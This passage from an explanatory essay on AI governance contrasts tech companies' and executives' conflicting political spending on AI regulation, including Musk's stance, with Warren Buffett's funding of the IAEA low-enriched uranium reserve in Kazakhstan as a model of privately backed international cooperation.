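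An executive risks little by asking the UN for rules, so what companies do at home is a better guide to what they want. At home, they disagree. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Musk called for a pause on training the most powerful models in March 2023, founded a company to build them the same year, and supported the California bill that his competitors opposed. Very rich people are therefore not united against regulation, although the side that wants less of it seems to have more money.

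A few very rich people have paid for international cooperation directly. In 2006, the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million toward a reserve of nuclear fuel under the IAEA, on condition that governments contributed twice as much. A country whose supplier cut it off for political reasons could buy fuel from the reserve, so it would have less need to enrich uranium itself. The United States, the EU, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates supplied the rest of the money, and the reserve has held uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010 with no votes against, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. Many developing countries had worried that richer states would use the reserve as a reason to deny them enrichment technology.
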